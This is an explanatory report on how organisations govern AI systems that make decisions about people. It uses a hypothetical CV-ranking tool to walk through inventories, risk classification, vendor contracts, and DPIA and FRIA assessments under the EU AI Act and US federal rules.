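# How organisations keep the AI systems they use under control: risk assessment, mitigation, auditing, appeals and quality management

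## What these controls are and where they come from

Organisations use AI systems to help make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, who gets a loan and whose benefit claim needs a second look. Controls are the measures an organisation takes to find out what harm these systems could do, reduce it, let others check the results and correct wrong decisions. The five types of control are risk assessment, mitigation, auditing, contesting (or appeal) and quality management.

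A hypothetical employer buys a tool for ranking job applicants and receives 10,000 applications a year. The tool passes 3,000 applicants and rejects 7,000, including 400 who met the employer's own requirements and should have passed. Those 400 are 4% of all applicants and about 5.7% of those rejected. Nobody at the employer knows which applicants were wrongly rejected or, without deliberate checking, how many there were.

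In a risk assessment, the employer would work out who might lose a fair chance, how often and with what consequences, and decide whether that is acceptable. Mitigation is whatever the employer then does to reduce the 400, such as having a recruiter read the borderline cases. In an audit, someone who neither built nor runs the tool would check the tool and the hiring process around it against stated criteria and report the result. Contesting lets a rejected applicant challenge the decision and have it reversed if it was wrong. Quality management is the written roles, procedures and checks that keep the other four going after the person who set them up changes jobs.

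### Deployers and providers

The EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, calls the employer the deployer, the organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The software company is the provider, which develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both definitions unchanged. The Act calls the applicant an "affected person".

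The provider has not tested its tool on this employer's applicants. It does not know where the employer will set the cut-off, and passing 2,000 applicants instead of 3,000 excludes another thousand people. It cannot tell whether the recruiters have learned to question a ranking or have twenty minutes to fill a shortlist. If the employer is pleased with the results for office jobs and starts ranking warehouse staff the same way, the provider will not hear about it. EU legislators relied on this reasoning in a preamble to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 93* reproduces. They wrote that deployers know the context and the people affected more precisely, so they can spot significant risks that nobody foresaw during development.

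The provider's legal duties have the same limit. Under Article 9, a provider must identify the foreseeable risks of its system, including those from foreseeable misuse, but only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. It must also consider the training it can expect a deployer to have and the "presumable context" of use. The provider therefore relies on assumptions about how an employer will use the system, which the employer can check directly.

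The employer, in turn, will seldom see the training data or hear what went wrong at the provider's other customers. Instead, it gets the instructions for use, in which the provider must state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could lead to harm and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

Deployers do not always realise that they are responsible for any of these controls. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a practitioner who prepares deployers for the Act describes repeatedly finding the same gaps, including the belief that compliance is the vendor's job. This is one person's experience with clients, not a survey. But the mistake is easy to make because most of the Act's text on high-risk systems concerns providers.

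Under Article 25, a deployer can also unintentionally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system to a high-risk one. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of a purchased tool would seem to fall under the third case, and would then have all the obligations of a software company that sells such a tool.

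### The frameworks that named the controls

The controls entered AI policy through a run of voluntary documents, and these divide up the ground differently.

In April 2019 an expert group presented its guidelines, described in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group set seven requirements, the last of which is accountability. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists its four parts as auditability, minimising and reporting negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress. Auditability here means that someone can assess the algorithms, the data and the design process. Trade-offs are conflicts between principles. According to cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, the group advised acknowledging them and settling them by "reasoned reflection". That advice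 gives little help to an employer deciding whether fewer wrong rejections justify more work for its recruiters.

The guidelines name auditing and redress. They cover risk assessment and mitigation in substance, by calling for negative impacts to be minimised and, elsewhere, for a fallback plan. Quality management is in neither the seven requirements nor the four parts of accountability. In July 2020 the group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers, so the organisation that answers the questions also evaluates the answers.

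The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its own AI principles in 2019. Under the transparency principle, people should understand an AI-based outcome and be able to challenge it. This ties the challenge to an explanation, but the principle does not specify who hears the challenge or whether that person can reverse the outcome.

*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), published by the Australian Government, has eight voluntary principles. The seventh, contestability, calls for a timely process by which people can challenge the use or outcome of a system that significantly affects them. The accompanying text adds a condition missing from the other documents, that people need sufficient access to the information the algorithm had and the inferences it drew for a challenge to work. Under a separate accountability principle, the responsible people must be identifiable and systems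 with a significant impact on someone's rights must be open to external review. Risk management is covered under reliability, and quality management again has no heading. In October 2025 the government published simpler guidance with six practices, which builds on the eight principles. The Australian Government's *Contestability* still gives agencies a set of questions to answer, including whether people will be told when an AI system has materially influenced an official action with a legal or similar effect on them.

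The American framework comes from a different tradition, that of organisational risk management. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, offers NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* as a voluntary resource for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It has four functions, for which arc42's *NIST AI RMF* gives short glosses:

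- **Govern** sets up the culture, policies and accountability for managing AI risk. The employer would decide here who answers for the ranking tool.
- **Map** identifies the system, its intended use, the people it touches and the risks. Which jobs, which applicants?
- **Measure** covers the choice of methods and metrics and the testing. This is where the employer would discover that there are about 400 wrong rejections.
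- **Manage** covers deciding which risks come first, responding to them and recovering when something goes wrong.

Most of that list concerns risk assessment and mitigation, and Govern is closer to quality management than anything in the ethics documents. No function is named for auditing or appeals, but NIST may still cover them in the more detailed categories and subcategories under each function. NIST warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions are not a checklist, nor necessarily a sequence. It is now revising the whole framework.

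The ethics documents start from the affected person and give little detail on how an organisation would deliver what they promise. NIST starts from the organisation. An employer that worked only from the ethics documents would promise redress without having the procedures to provide it. If it worked only from NIST, it would have good procedures, but applicants would have no way to start them.

### From principles to duties

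Lawmakers turned advice on AI into law using an older idea, risk-based regulation. It became popular in Britain in the 1990s as an answer to complaints of over-regulation, and regulators later took it up in food safety, finance and other fields (Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). A regulator with limited time sorts activities by how much harm they might do, concentrates on the worst and leaves the rest mostly alone. The European Commission proposed an AI law on this pattern in 2021. The Commission's page *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. The Commission says there that it legislated because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged in, for example, a hiring decision, and because existing law did not deal with this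 well enough.

Fry criticises the model, arguing that some AI harms are not risks in the proper sense, because nobody can calculate their probability or size, and that the choice of what counts as a risk already favours some people's interests over others'. The objection has less force for the 400 wrong rejections, which the employer can estimate by re-reading a sample of CVs. It has more force if half the employers in a city buy the same tool and all reject the same people, a pattern that no single deployer's figures would show.

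*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces how the US federal government has added and removed rules for its own AI systems. From December 2020, agencies had to list their uses of AI. A 2024 memorandum also required notice to the people affected, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-out. Dropping notice makes appeal less useful, because people rarely contest the use of a system they have not heard of.

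Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council and read 49 documents from 19 states. On that basis, they distinguish a duty on an organisation from a right that a person can invoke, a difference that matters for every control. North Carolina's framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. Even a binding rule does not guarantee action. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

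The AI Act turns the principles into duties and splits them between provider and deployer. Set against the five controls, the split for high-risk systems looks like this:

| Control | Provider (Articles 9 to 17) | Deployer (Articles 26 and 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Manage risks throughout the system's life (9) | Assess the impact on fundamental rights, for some deployers only (27) |
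| Mitigation | Reduce risks by design, examine data for bias, make human oversight possible (9, 10, 14) | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, use suitable input data, suspend use if a serious risk appears (26) |
| Records and auditing | Write technical documentation, build in logging, pass a conformity assessment (11, 12, 16) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (26) |
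| Contesting | No appeal duty | Tell people that the system helps decide about them (26) |
| Quality management | Run a documented system (17) | No equivalent duty |

The right-hand column lists fewer duties than an employer might expect. Only public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers in certain credit and insurance uses must carry out the impact assessment, so an ordinary private employer does not have to. That employer could comply fully with Article 26 without ever commissioning an audit, hearing an appeal or setting up a quality management system. Other instruments fill some of these gaps. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

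### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of the duties in the table applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only when supporting measures were ready, but according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed dates.

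The main argument for waiting is that standards are missing. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification officially recognised by the EU, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that the regulator agrees. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, shows how far behind the work is. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the texts in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management for providers. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs without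 good reason.

But the delay also affects the people the rules are meant to protect. At 400 wrong rejections a year, this one employer would wrongly reject about 533 applicants in sixteen more months. The Act would not have prevented all of those rejections, perhaps not even most, but it would have given the applicants a right to know that a tool had ranked them.

The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. Systems already on the market before the new date come under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the amending law's preamble, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A provider that sells its first copy of a ranking tool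 in November 2027 could keep selling it to new employers for years without meeting the requirements.

The argument from standards is also much stronger when applied to providers than to deployers. An employer needs no harmonised standard to name a competent overseer, keep logs or tell applicants about the tool, but legislators postponed those duties along with the rest. One reply is that a deployer can hardly follow instructions that the provider has not yet had to write, or keep logs that the system does not produce. That reply applies to part of Article 26, but not to the duty to tell applicants.

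Two other changes in the amendment affect deployers directly. Legislators accepted that bias can come from a deployer's actions as well as from the provider's design, and they extended to deployers a narrow permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The employer may therefore check whether its 400 wrong rejections fall mostly on one group, though Orrick notes that the amendment does not require anyone to check. Legislators also softened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support it.

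### How the controls depend on one another

If one of the 400 complains, a reviewer needs the application as the tool received it, the score, the cut-off on that day and a note of whether any person looked at the application to judge her case. If the employer kept none of this, the reviewer can only run the tool again, possibly in a newer version, or accept the original decision. The employer therefore has to start keeping these records well before anyone appeals.

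An auditor also needs a criterion, which in this case is the number of wrong rejections the employer decided beforehand would be too many. Without one, she may know that 400 of 7,000 rejections were wrong, but she cannot report whether the tool passed or failed. The criterion should come from the risk assessment. If the employer never set one, the auditor must use her own or check only that the paperwork exists.

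The employer then has to use both results to update its risk assessment. Suppose ten applicants win their appeals, and eight of them had taken several years out of work to raise children. The employer can invite the ten to interview and close the files, or it can also conclude that the tool marks applicants down for career breaks, record this in the risk assessment as a known cause of wrong rejections, and look for the same pattern among the 390 who never complained.

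## Listing the systems, classifying them and naming who is responsible

An organisation can't assess or audit an AI system, or hear appeals against its decisions, if the people responsible for those controls don't know the system exists. Organisations therefore start with an AI inventory, which lists the AI systems they use, what each one is for and who is responsible for it.

The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published no list of its AI systems from 2021 through 2024, although federal rules required a public list every year. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, officials told Congress's auditors that this was partly because they believed they had no qualifying systems, although they had at least one in use. The SBA published its first list in March 2026, with seven entries. In September the agency's inspector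 general found that the list left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers replied that a model that might flag a loan as fraudulent was not a high-impact use.

### Finding the systems

An organisation can look for AI in its purchase records, in scans of its software and in what staff declare. Purchase records miss free tools and features added by updates, and scans miss AI used on a recruiter's own phone or a contractor's laptop. Staff can declare these uses, but only if they recognise the tool as AI and are willing to admit using it. The organisation should compare all three sources and look into anything that appears in only one.

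New York's governments have relied mainly on agencies to declare the AI tools they use, and State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli has audited the results three times. His first audit covered four New York City agencies (child welfare, police, education and buildings) from January 2019 to November 2022. City agencies had reported 23 tools in 2020, and the city published 16 of them, according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). The education department had not reported software that uses AI to write lesson plans. The buildings department let approved facade inspectors use AI but did not think it had to oversee this, so it did not know which tools they used. Only the child welfare agency kept detailed records.

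DiNapoli's office checked again in April 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and begun a partly voluntary risk-assessment process, but still had no complete inventory and still depended on agencies to report their own tools. The auditors rated all three of their 2023 recommendations "partially implemented", and Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving a tool. City officials pointed out that their latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That could reflect better reporting or more AI use, and it doesn't show how many tools are missing.

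The audit of New York's state government, published in April 2025, covered the agencies for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport from January 2019 to November 2024. The auditors found no statewide inventory of AI systems. They also found that the motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, against the view of the state's technology office, according to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

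The state published its first inventory that December, listing 19 programs from 13 of about 100 agencies. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that the facial recognition software, in use since 2010, was still missing. It also reports that, according to state contracts, the State Police use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats, but only another agency had listed it. The omission may be legitimate, because agencies can ask to withhold entries for safety or privacy reasons. But the technology office had not independently validated the list, and comparing it with contract records would at least have prompted the office to ask about the omission.

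### What an entry contains

An inventory should list uses rather than products, because the same product can be harmless in one use and risky in another. If the employer extends its ranking tool from office jobs to warehouse jobs, the inventory needs a second entry. Each entry also needs a permanent identifier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) could not reliably track federal AI uses from one year to the next, partly because some agencies had not assigned them permanent identifiers.

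The employer's entry might look like this before any assessment:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and status | HR-014, in use |
| Use | Ranks applicants for office jobs; nobody reads applications below the cut-off |
| Product | Purchased ranking tool, with provider's name and current version |
| People affected | 10,000 applicants a year, of whom 7,000 are rejected |
| Data used | CVs and application forms |
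| Business owner | Head of recruitment |
| Reviewer | Data protection and compliance manager |
| Classification | High-risk under the AI Act, because it is used for hiring |
| Known errors | Number of wrong rejections unknown; no test on our own applicants |
| Contract gaps | No access to logs, no notice of changes |
| Next step | Full assessment, with a due date |

The "unknown" is useful because it gives the assessor her first job. Dhiman (2026) warns in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that security, risk and legal teams often build separate inventories for separate frameworks. One shared list with a few extra columns stops each team from assuming that another has covered the tool.

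### Deciding which uses need a full assessment

In triage, the organisation quickly sorts the entries by purpose and effect. It checks whether the output influences a decision about a person, whether the purpose is on a legal list, how badly a mistake could hurt someone, and whether anyone would notice the mistake. A tool that suggests meeting times needs no further assessment. The ranking tool meets every criterion for a full assessment.

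Under the AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on whether its purpose is on the Act's list. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

The US government puts more weight on the role an AI system's output plays in a decision. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office (OMB) memorandum known as M-25-21, calls a use high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including pre-employment screening for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption in writing. Human oversight alone does not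 remove a use from the high-impact category.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the agency argued that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning provides the justification for the decision. The agency's technology chief thought other agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly influence a hiring decision without being subject to the safeguards for high-impact AI.

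The argument doesn't work for the invented employer. Its recruiters read only the applications that the tool passes, and all 400 mistakes are among the ones it rejects. Nobody has independently reviewed the rejections, so by the personnel office's own reasoning the tool is their principal basis.

In 2025, agencies ruled that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings found that agencies downgraded 32 uses in 2025 that they had treated as risky in 2024, more than half of them on the "principal basis" ground, and upgraded eight. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more trivial uses, but a short assessment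 of each would take little work. The employer could also require the reviewer to sign off on every downgrade, so that the owner who would have to do the extra work doesn't decide alone whether it is necessary.

### What follows from the label

For each high-impact use, a federal agency must carry out seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- continuing monitoring
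- training for operators
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the system. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

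FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and took four others out of deployment or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact, which removed the obligation. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither answered nor posted an update.

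Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt in August 2026 from OMB's data, lists 445 high-impact uses. Of these, 37 (8%) have a completed impact assessment and 16 (4%) have an established appeal process. About 71% of the answers on each safeguard are blank.

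These numbers probably understate what agencies have done. A blank entry does not show that a safeguard is missing, and many of the 445 uses are not yet deployed. The register also shows each safeguard as established for at most 47 uses, although Veterans Affairs alone says that it complied for 90, so the data seem to omit at least some of the April updates. In December 2024, under the previous rules, agencies reported impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses then classed as affecting rights or safety, according to the government's own *AI in Action*. The categories differ and both sets of figures are self-reported, so the fall does not prove that agencies stopped doing assessments, but outsiders can now confirm far fewer of them. Some gaps are real, though. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the Internal Revenue Service has hundreds of AI uses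 and had not assessed the risks of some of them by September 2026.

### New features, chatbots and agents

A routine update can add AI to software an organisation already uses. The employer's recruitment software, for example, might gain a "best match" sort order. Federal agencies can leave common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, out of their definition of an AI system. This spares them from listing every spell-checker, but it could also leave a sort order for applicants unlisted. The US International Trade Commission lists such features in a short table in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), with the use (sorting incoming email, for example), the product and the approximate number of licences. The employer could do the same, and write a full entry once a feature affects decisions about people.

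General chatbots are harder to classify because they have no fixed purpose. *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a post on the small blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that the Veterans Affairs inspector general found staff using two of them to draft clinical notes without the high-impact safeguards. It says the department likened the chatbots to search engines. A recruiter who pastes forty CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five is using it as a screening tool, but a software scan will show only that she opened it. The employer therefore has to ask its recruiters how they draw up shortlists, and allow chatbots in decisions about people only for uses that have their own entry in the list of systems.

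AI agents plan a task and call other software to carry it out, so their risk depends partly on how their tools combine. Suppose the employer gives an agent access to the ranking tool, a calendar and email so that it can fill interview slots. The calendar and email look harmless in the inventory, but combined with the ranking tool they let the agent reject an applicant and notify her before anyone has looked at her case. The agent's entry should therefore cover which tools it can call, what data it can read and what it can do without approval. The employer should review the entry whenever it adds a tool. Dhiman finds a widening gap between agents and all three main frameworks (the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001), so for now employers will have to work out much of this themselves.

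### When a deployer becomes the provider

An employer that rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes an AI system can become its provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. If the employer only rebrands a high-risk system, a contract can allocate the provider's duties differently.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Passing 2,000 applicants instead of 3,000 is probably not a substantial modification if the cut-off is a documented setting. Retraining the tool on the employer's past hires probably is one, unless the provider planned for it. Using the scores to choose whom to make redundant is probably one too.

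Once the employer becomes the provider, the original company is no longer the provider of that system. The original company must normally still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An employer that ranks CVs with a chatbot whose terms forbid this could therefore have to provide technical documentation for a model whose inner workings it has never seen.

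Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, advise customers not to rely on the vendor's classification, because integrating or modifying a system can change its legal treatment. They note that how much modification this takes is open to interpretation. The inventory entry should therefore record both the provider's intended purpose and the system's actual use, so that a reviewer can spot a mismatch before it creates new duties.

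### Who answers for the system

The business owner is the manager whose work the system serves, here the head of recruitment. She decides how to use the tool, keeps its entry up to date and answers for the tool's mistakes. A reviewer from compliance or data protection checks her assessment. An approval committee with members from legal, IT and human resources decides on high-risk uses and settles disagreements between the owner and the reviewer. Internal audit later checks whether the process works and reports to the board, not to the head of recruitment.

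Risk managers call this arrangement the three lines model. The first line is the business owner and her staff, who manage the risk day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which independently checks the other two.

The weakness of independent review is that the reviewer depends on the system's owner for information. If she asks how many good applicants a hiring tool rejects and the head of recruitment sends only the vendor's brochure, she has only the vendor's claims to assess. Under M-25-21, the reviewer of an impact assessment must not have been involved in development, and the person who accepts the risk must see her comments and sign. These rules keep her judgement separate from the owner's but don't give her better evidence. Sometimes the owner doesn't have that evidence either. New York's police told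 DiNapoli's auditors that NIST had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but City & State reports that the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided what accuracy was acceptable.

A reviewer with her own access to the applications could pick 200 rejected ones at random and have recruiters from another team read them. At the employer's true error rate, she would expect to find about eleven wrong rejections, enough to challenge a claim that the tool makes almost no mistakes. New York State's technology office, by contrast, dropped a rule that required certain agencies to assess risks jointly with it, New York Focus reports, and its director told legislators that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk".

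Federal chief AI officers have a further conflict because they must promote AI adoption while also overseeing compliance and deciding on waivers. Naming individuals can also fail if they leave. According to Bureaucracy Times, the officials responsible for fixes that Veterans Affairs had promised by April 2027 had already left. The employer should assign each duty to a post and update the name whenever the holder changes.

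### What to get from the vendor

Much of what the owner and reviewer need is in the vendor's hands, and the employer has the most leverage before it signs. The contract should secure:

- **test results**, including error rates for different groups of applicants, and a description of the people in the test data
- **limits of use**, meaning the jobs, languages and types of application for which the vendor has not tested the tool
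- **notice of changes**, early enough to retest before a new version goes live
- **access to logs**, so that the employer can reconstruct an individual decision
- **access for auditors**, including outside ones

New York's prison agency uses AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls, but its contract did not address reducing bias, according to GovTech. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight* (2025) reports that the vendor claimed to have mitigated bias, but the auditors could not verify that this had worked.

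Vendors may refuse some of this on grounds of intellectual property or security, and Okoro and Radeljić note that customers may lack the contractual rights to insist. Vought says agencies can still test the system by querying the service and observing its outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. He also tells them to make sure that vendors have not trained on the test data, which would inflate the results. The employer could send the vendor a few hundred old applications that its recruiters have already judged, withhold the judgements, and compare them with the system's answers.

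An AI system often involves more than one vendor. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) reviewed the research on AI hiring tools and three laws that govern them, without testing any tool themselves. They conclude that bias can come from how components interact. For example, one company's software might turn a CV into data and record a career break as missing experience. A second company's model then ranks applicants by experience, and the employer sets the cut-off. Each company's component could pass its own test while the combination rejects parents who took time off. The employer is usually legally liable, even though it and its vendors each see only part of the system.

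Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. That seems too strong for auditing results, because the employer has every application and outcome and can estimate how many applicants were wrongly rejected without looking inside any component. But the employer can't find out alone which component caused the errors. It needs a contract that obliges the main vendor to name its suppliers and help trace errors through their products.

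## Assessing the risks before and during use

The employer's inventory entry lists the number of wrong rejections as unknown and a full assessment as due. In a risk assessment, the employer estimates this number, compares the estimate with a limit, and decides whether and how to use the tool. Most of the difficulty is in deciding exactly what to estimate and how good the evidence has to be.

### An assessment step by step

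The head of recruitment does the assessment, and the compliance manager checks it. The head of recruitment first sets the context by writing down what the tool does, for which jobs, where the cut-off is, who reads the results and what the employer would do without the tool. The last item can change the verdict. If the tool wrongly rejects 400 good applicants a year, it is an improvement on recruiters who would wrongly reject 600 working by hand, but it is hard to defend if they would reject only 100.

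The employer also sets the criterion at this stage, for example at most 250 wrong rejections a year. If she waits for the test results, she will be tempted to pick a number just above them.

Next she lists the possible harms and who would bear them. Each entry should name a cause and a group, so that she can count the cases. For example, she can test "the tool marks down applicants who took more than two years out of work to raise children", but "bias" is too vague. Her list might also include foreign qualifications that the tool doesn't recognise and CV layouts that it misreads. Harms to the employer, such as lawsuits and missed hires, belong in a separate column, because the employer can choose to risk its own money but has no right to risk an applicant's chances.

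Then she estimates how likely each harm is, by testing the tool on old applications before it goes live or by having recruiters re-read a random sample of rejections once it is in use. Suppose they find 11 mistakes in a sample of 200. That is 5.5%, which would mean 385 mistakes among the year's 7,000 rejections. But with such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%, or about 200 to 700 people a year, so she can't tell whether the tool meets the limit of 250.

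If recruiters re-read 1,000 rejections and find 57 mistakes, the range narrows to roughly 300 to 510, and the tool fails. At five minutes per application, the larger sample takes about 83 hours, or two weeks of one recruiter's time. The range accounts only for sampling error, not for suitable applicants whom recruiters also overlook because they share the tool's biases.

Severity is harder to measure because it depends on circumstances that a CV doesn't show. One wrong rejection does little harm to an applicant with three other interviews, but it may do a great deal to someone in a town with one large employer.

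If the estimate is above the limit, the employer must drop the tool, use it differently, or have a named person accept the excess. The assessor records the decision and sets a date for the next review. She also lists events that should reopen the assessment sooner, such as a new version, a different cut-off or an extension to warehouse jobs. She still needs the date because the mix of applicants can change slowly without any single event to prompt a review.

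### What the standards add

Three international standards give guidance on this process. ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, covers risks of every kind. Under it, organisations first set the scope, context and criteria, then identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks, consulting people and monitoring throughout. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice are usually the organisation's own. An applicant missing out on a job then counts as a risk only if the employer has made fair treatment one of its objectives.

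ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies that structure to AI. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* as a set of techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks specific to AI. It covers sources of risk that a general standard leaves out, such as the training data and the degree of automation.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) fills a gap in ISO 31000 by covering an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, including when to assess them and what to record. It suits an employer that wants to start with the effects on job applicants. None of the three documents specifies how many wrong rejections are too many.

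### The two assessments in EU law

EU law requires two overlapping assessments. The older is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), under Article 35 of the GDPR. An organisation must carry one out before processing personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. APDCAT's *DPIA template*, from the Catalan data protection authority, repeats EU regulators' list of warning signs, which includes scoring people, automated decisions with a significant effect, large-scale data, vulnerable people and new technology. The ranking tool has at least three of these.

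In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the organisation describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures against them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts. These rules already apply to private companies, and the DPIA is the compulsory assessment for an ordinary private employer in the EU.

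A DPIA is meant to cover all of a person's rights, but in practice it tends to focus on data. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, quotes an expert note for the European Commission which found, from an analysis of DPIA practice, that assessors pay limited attention to other rights. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines both assessments in one 64-page form, has about 40 pages on data protection and five on other rights. A short form can still be good, but an assessor who has just filled in 40 pages on data may have little energy left to consider other effects, such as job losses.

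The newer assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA, under Article 27 of the AI Act. It binds public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. If the invented employer were a city council, it would have to do one. Article 27 lists six elements:

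| Required element | What a council with the same tool might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Ranks applicants for office jobs; recruiters read only those above the cut-off |
| Period and frequency of use | All year, about 10,000 applications |
| People and groups likely to be affected | All applicants, particularly those with career breaks or foreign qualifications |
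| Specific risks of harm to them | 300 to 510 wrong rejections a year; causes not yet tested |
| Human oversight | Two recruiters re-read a sample of rejections every week |
| Measures if the risks materialise | Stop ranking, re-read the applications concerned, hear complaints |

The deployer must complete the assessment before first use and update it when any element changes. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has done, and a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can supply some of the answers. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results.

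On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the six elements and comes with a notice explaining who must do the assessment and when. The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's rights agency. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. The final version will also be available as an online tool.

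Article 27 sets no limit on acceptable risk, and a council doesn't need the authority to approve its assessment before using the tool. A council could report 510 wrong rejections a year and still use it. The GDPR is stricter, since an organisation left with a high risk must at least wait for the data protection authority's advice before going ahead.

### Canada's points and levels

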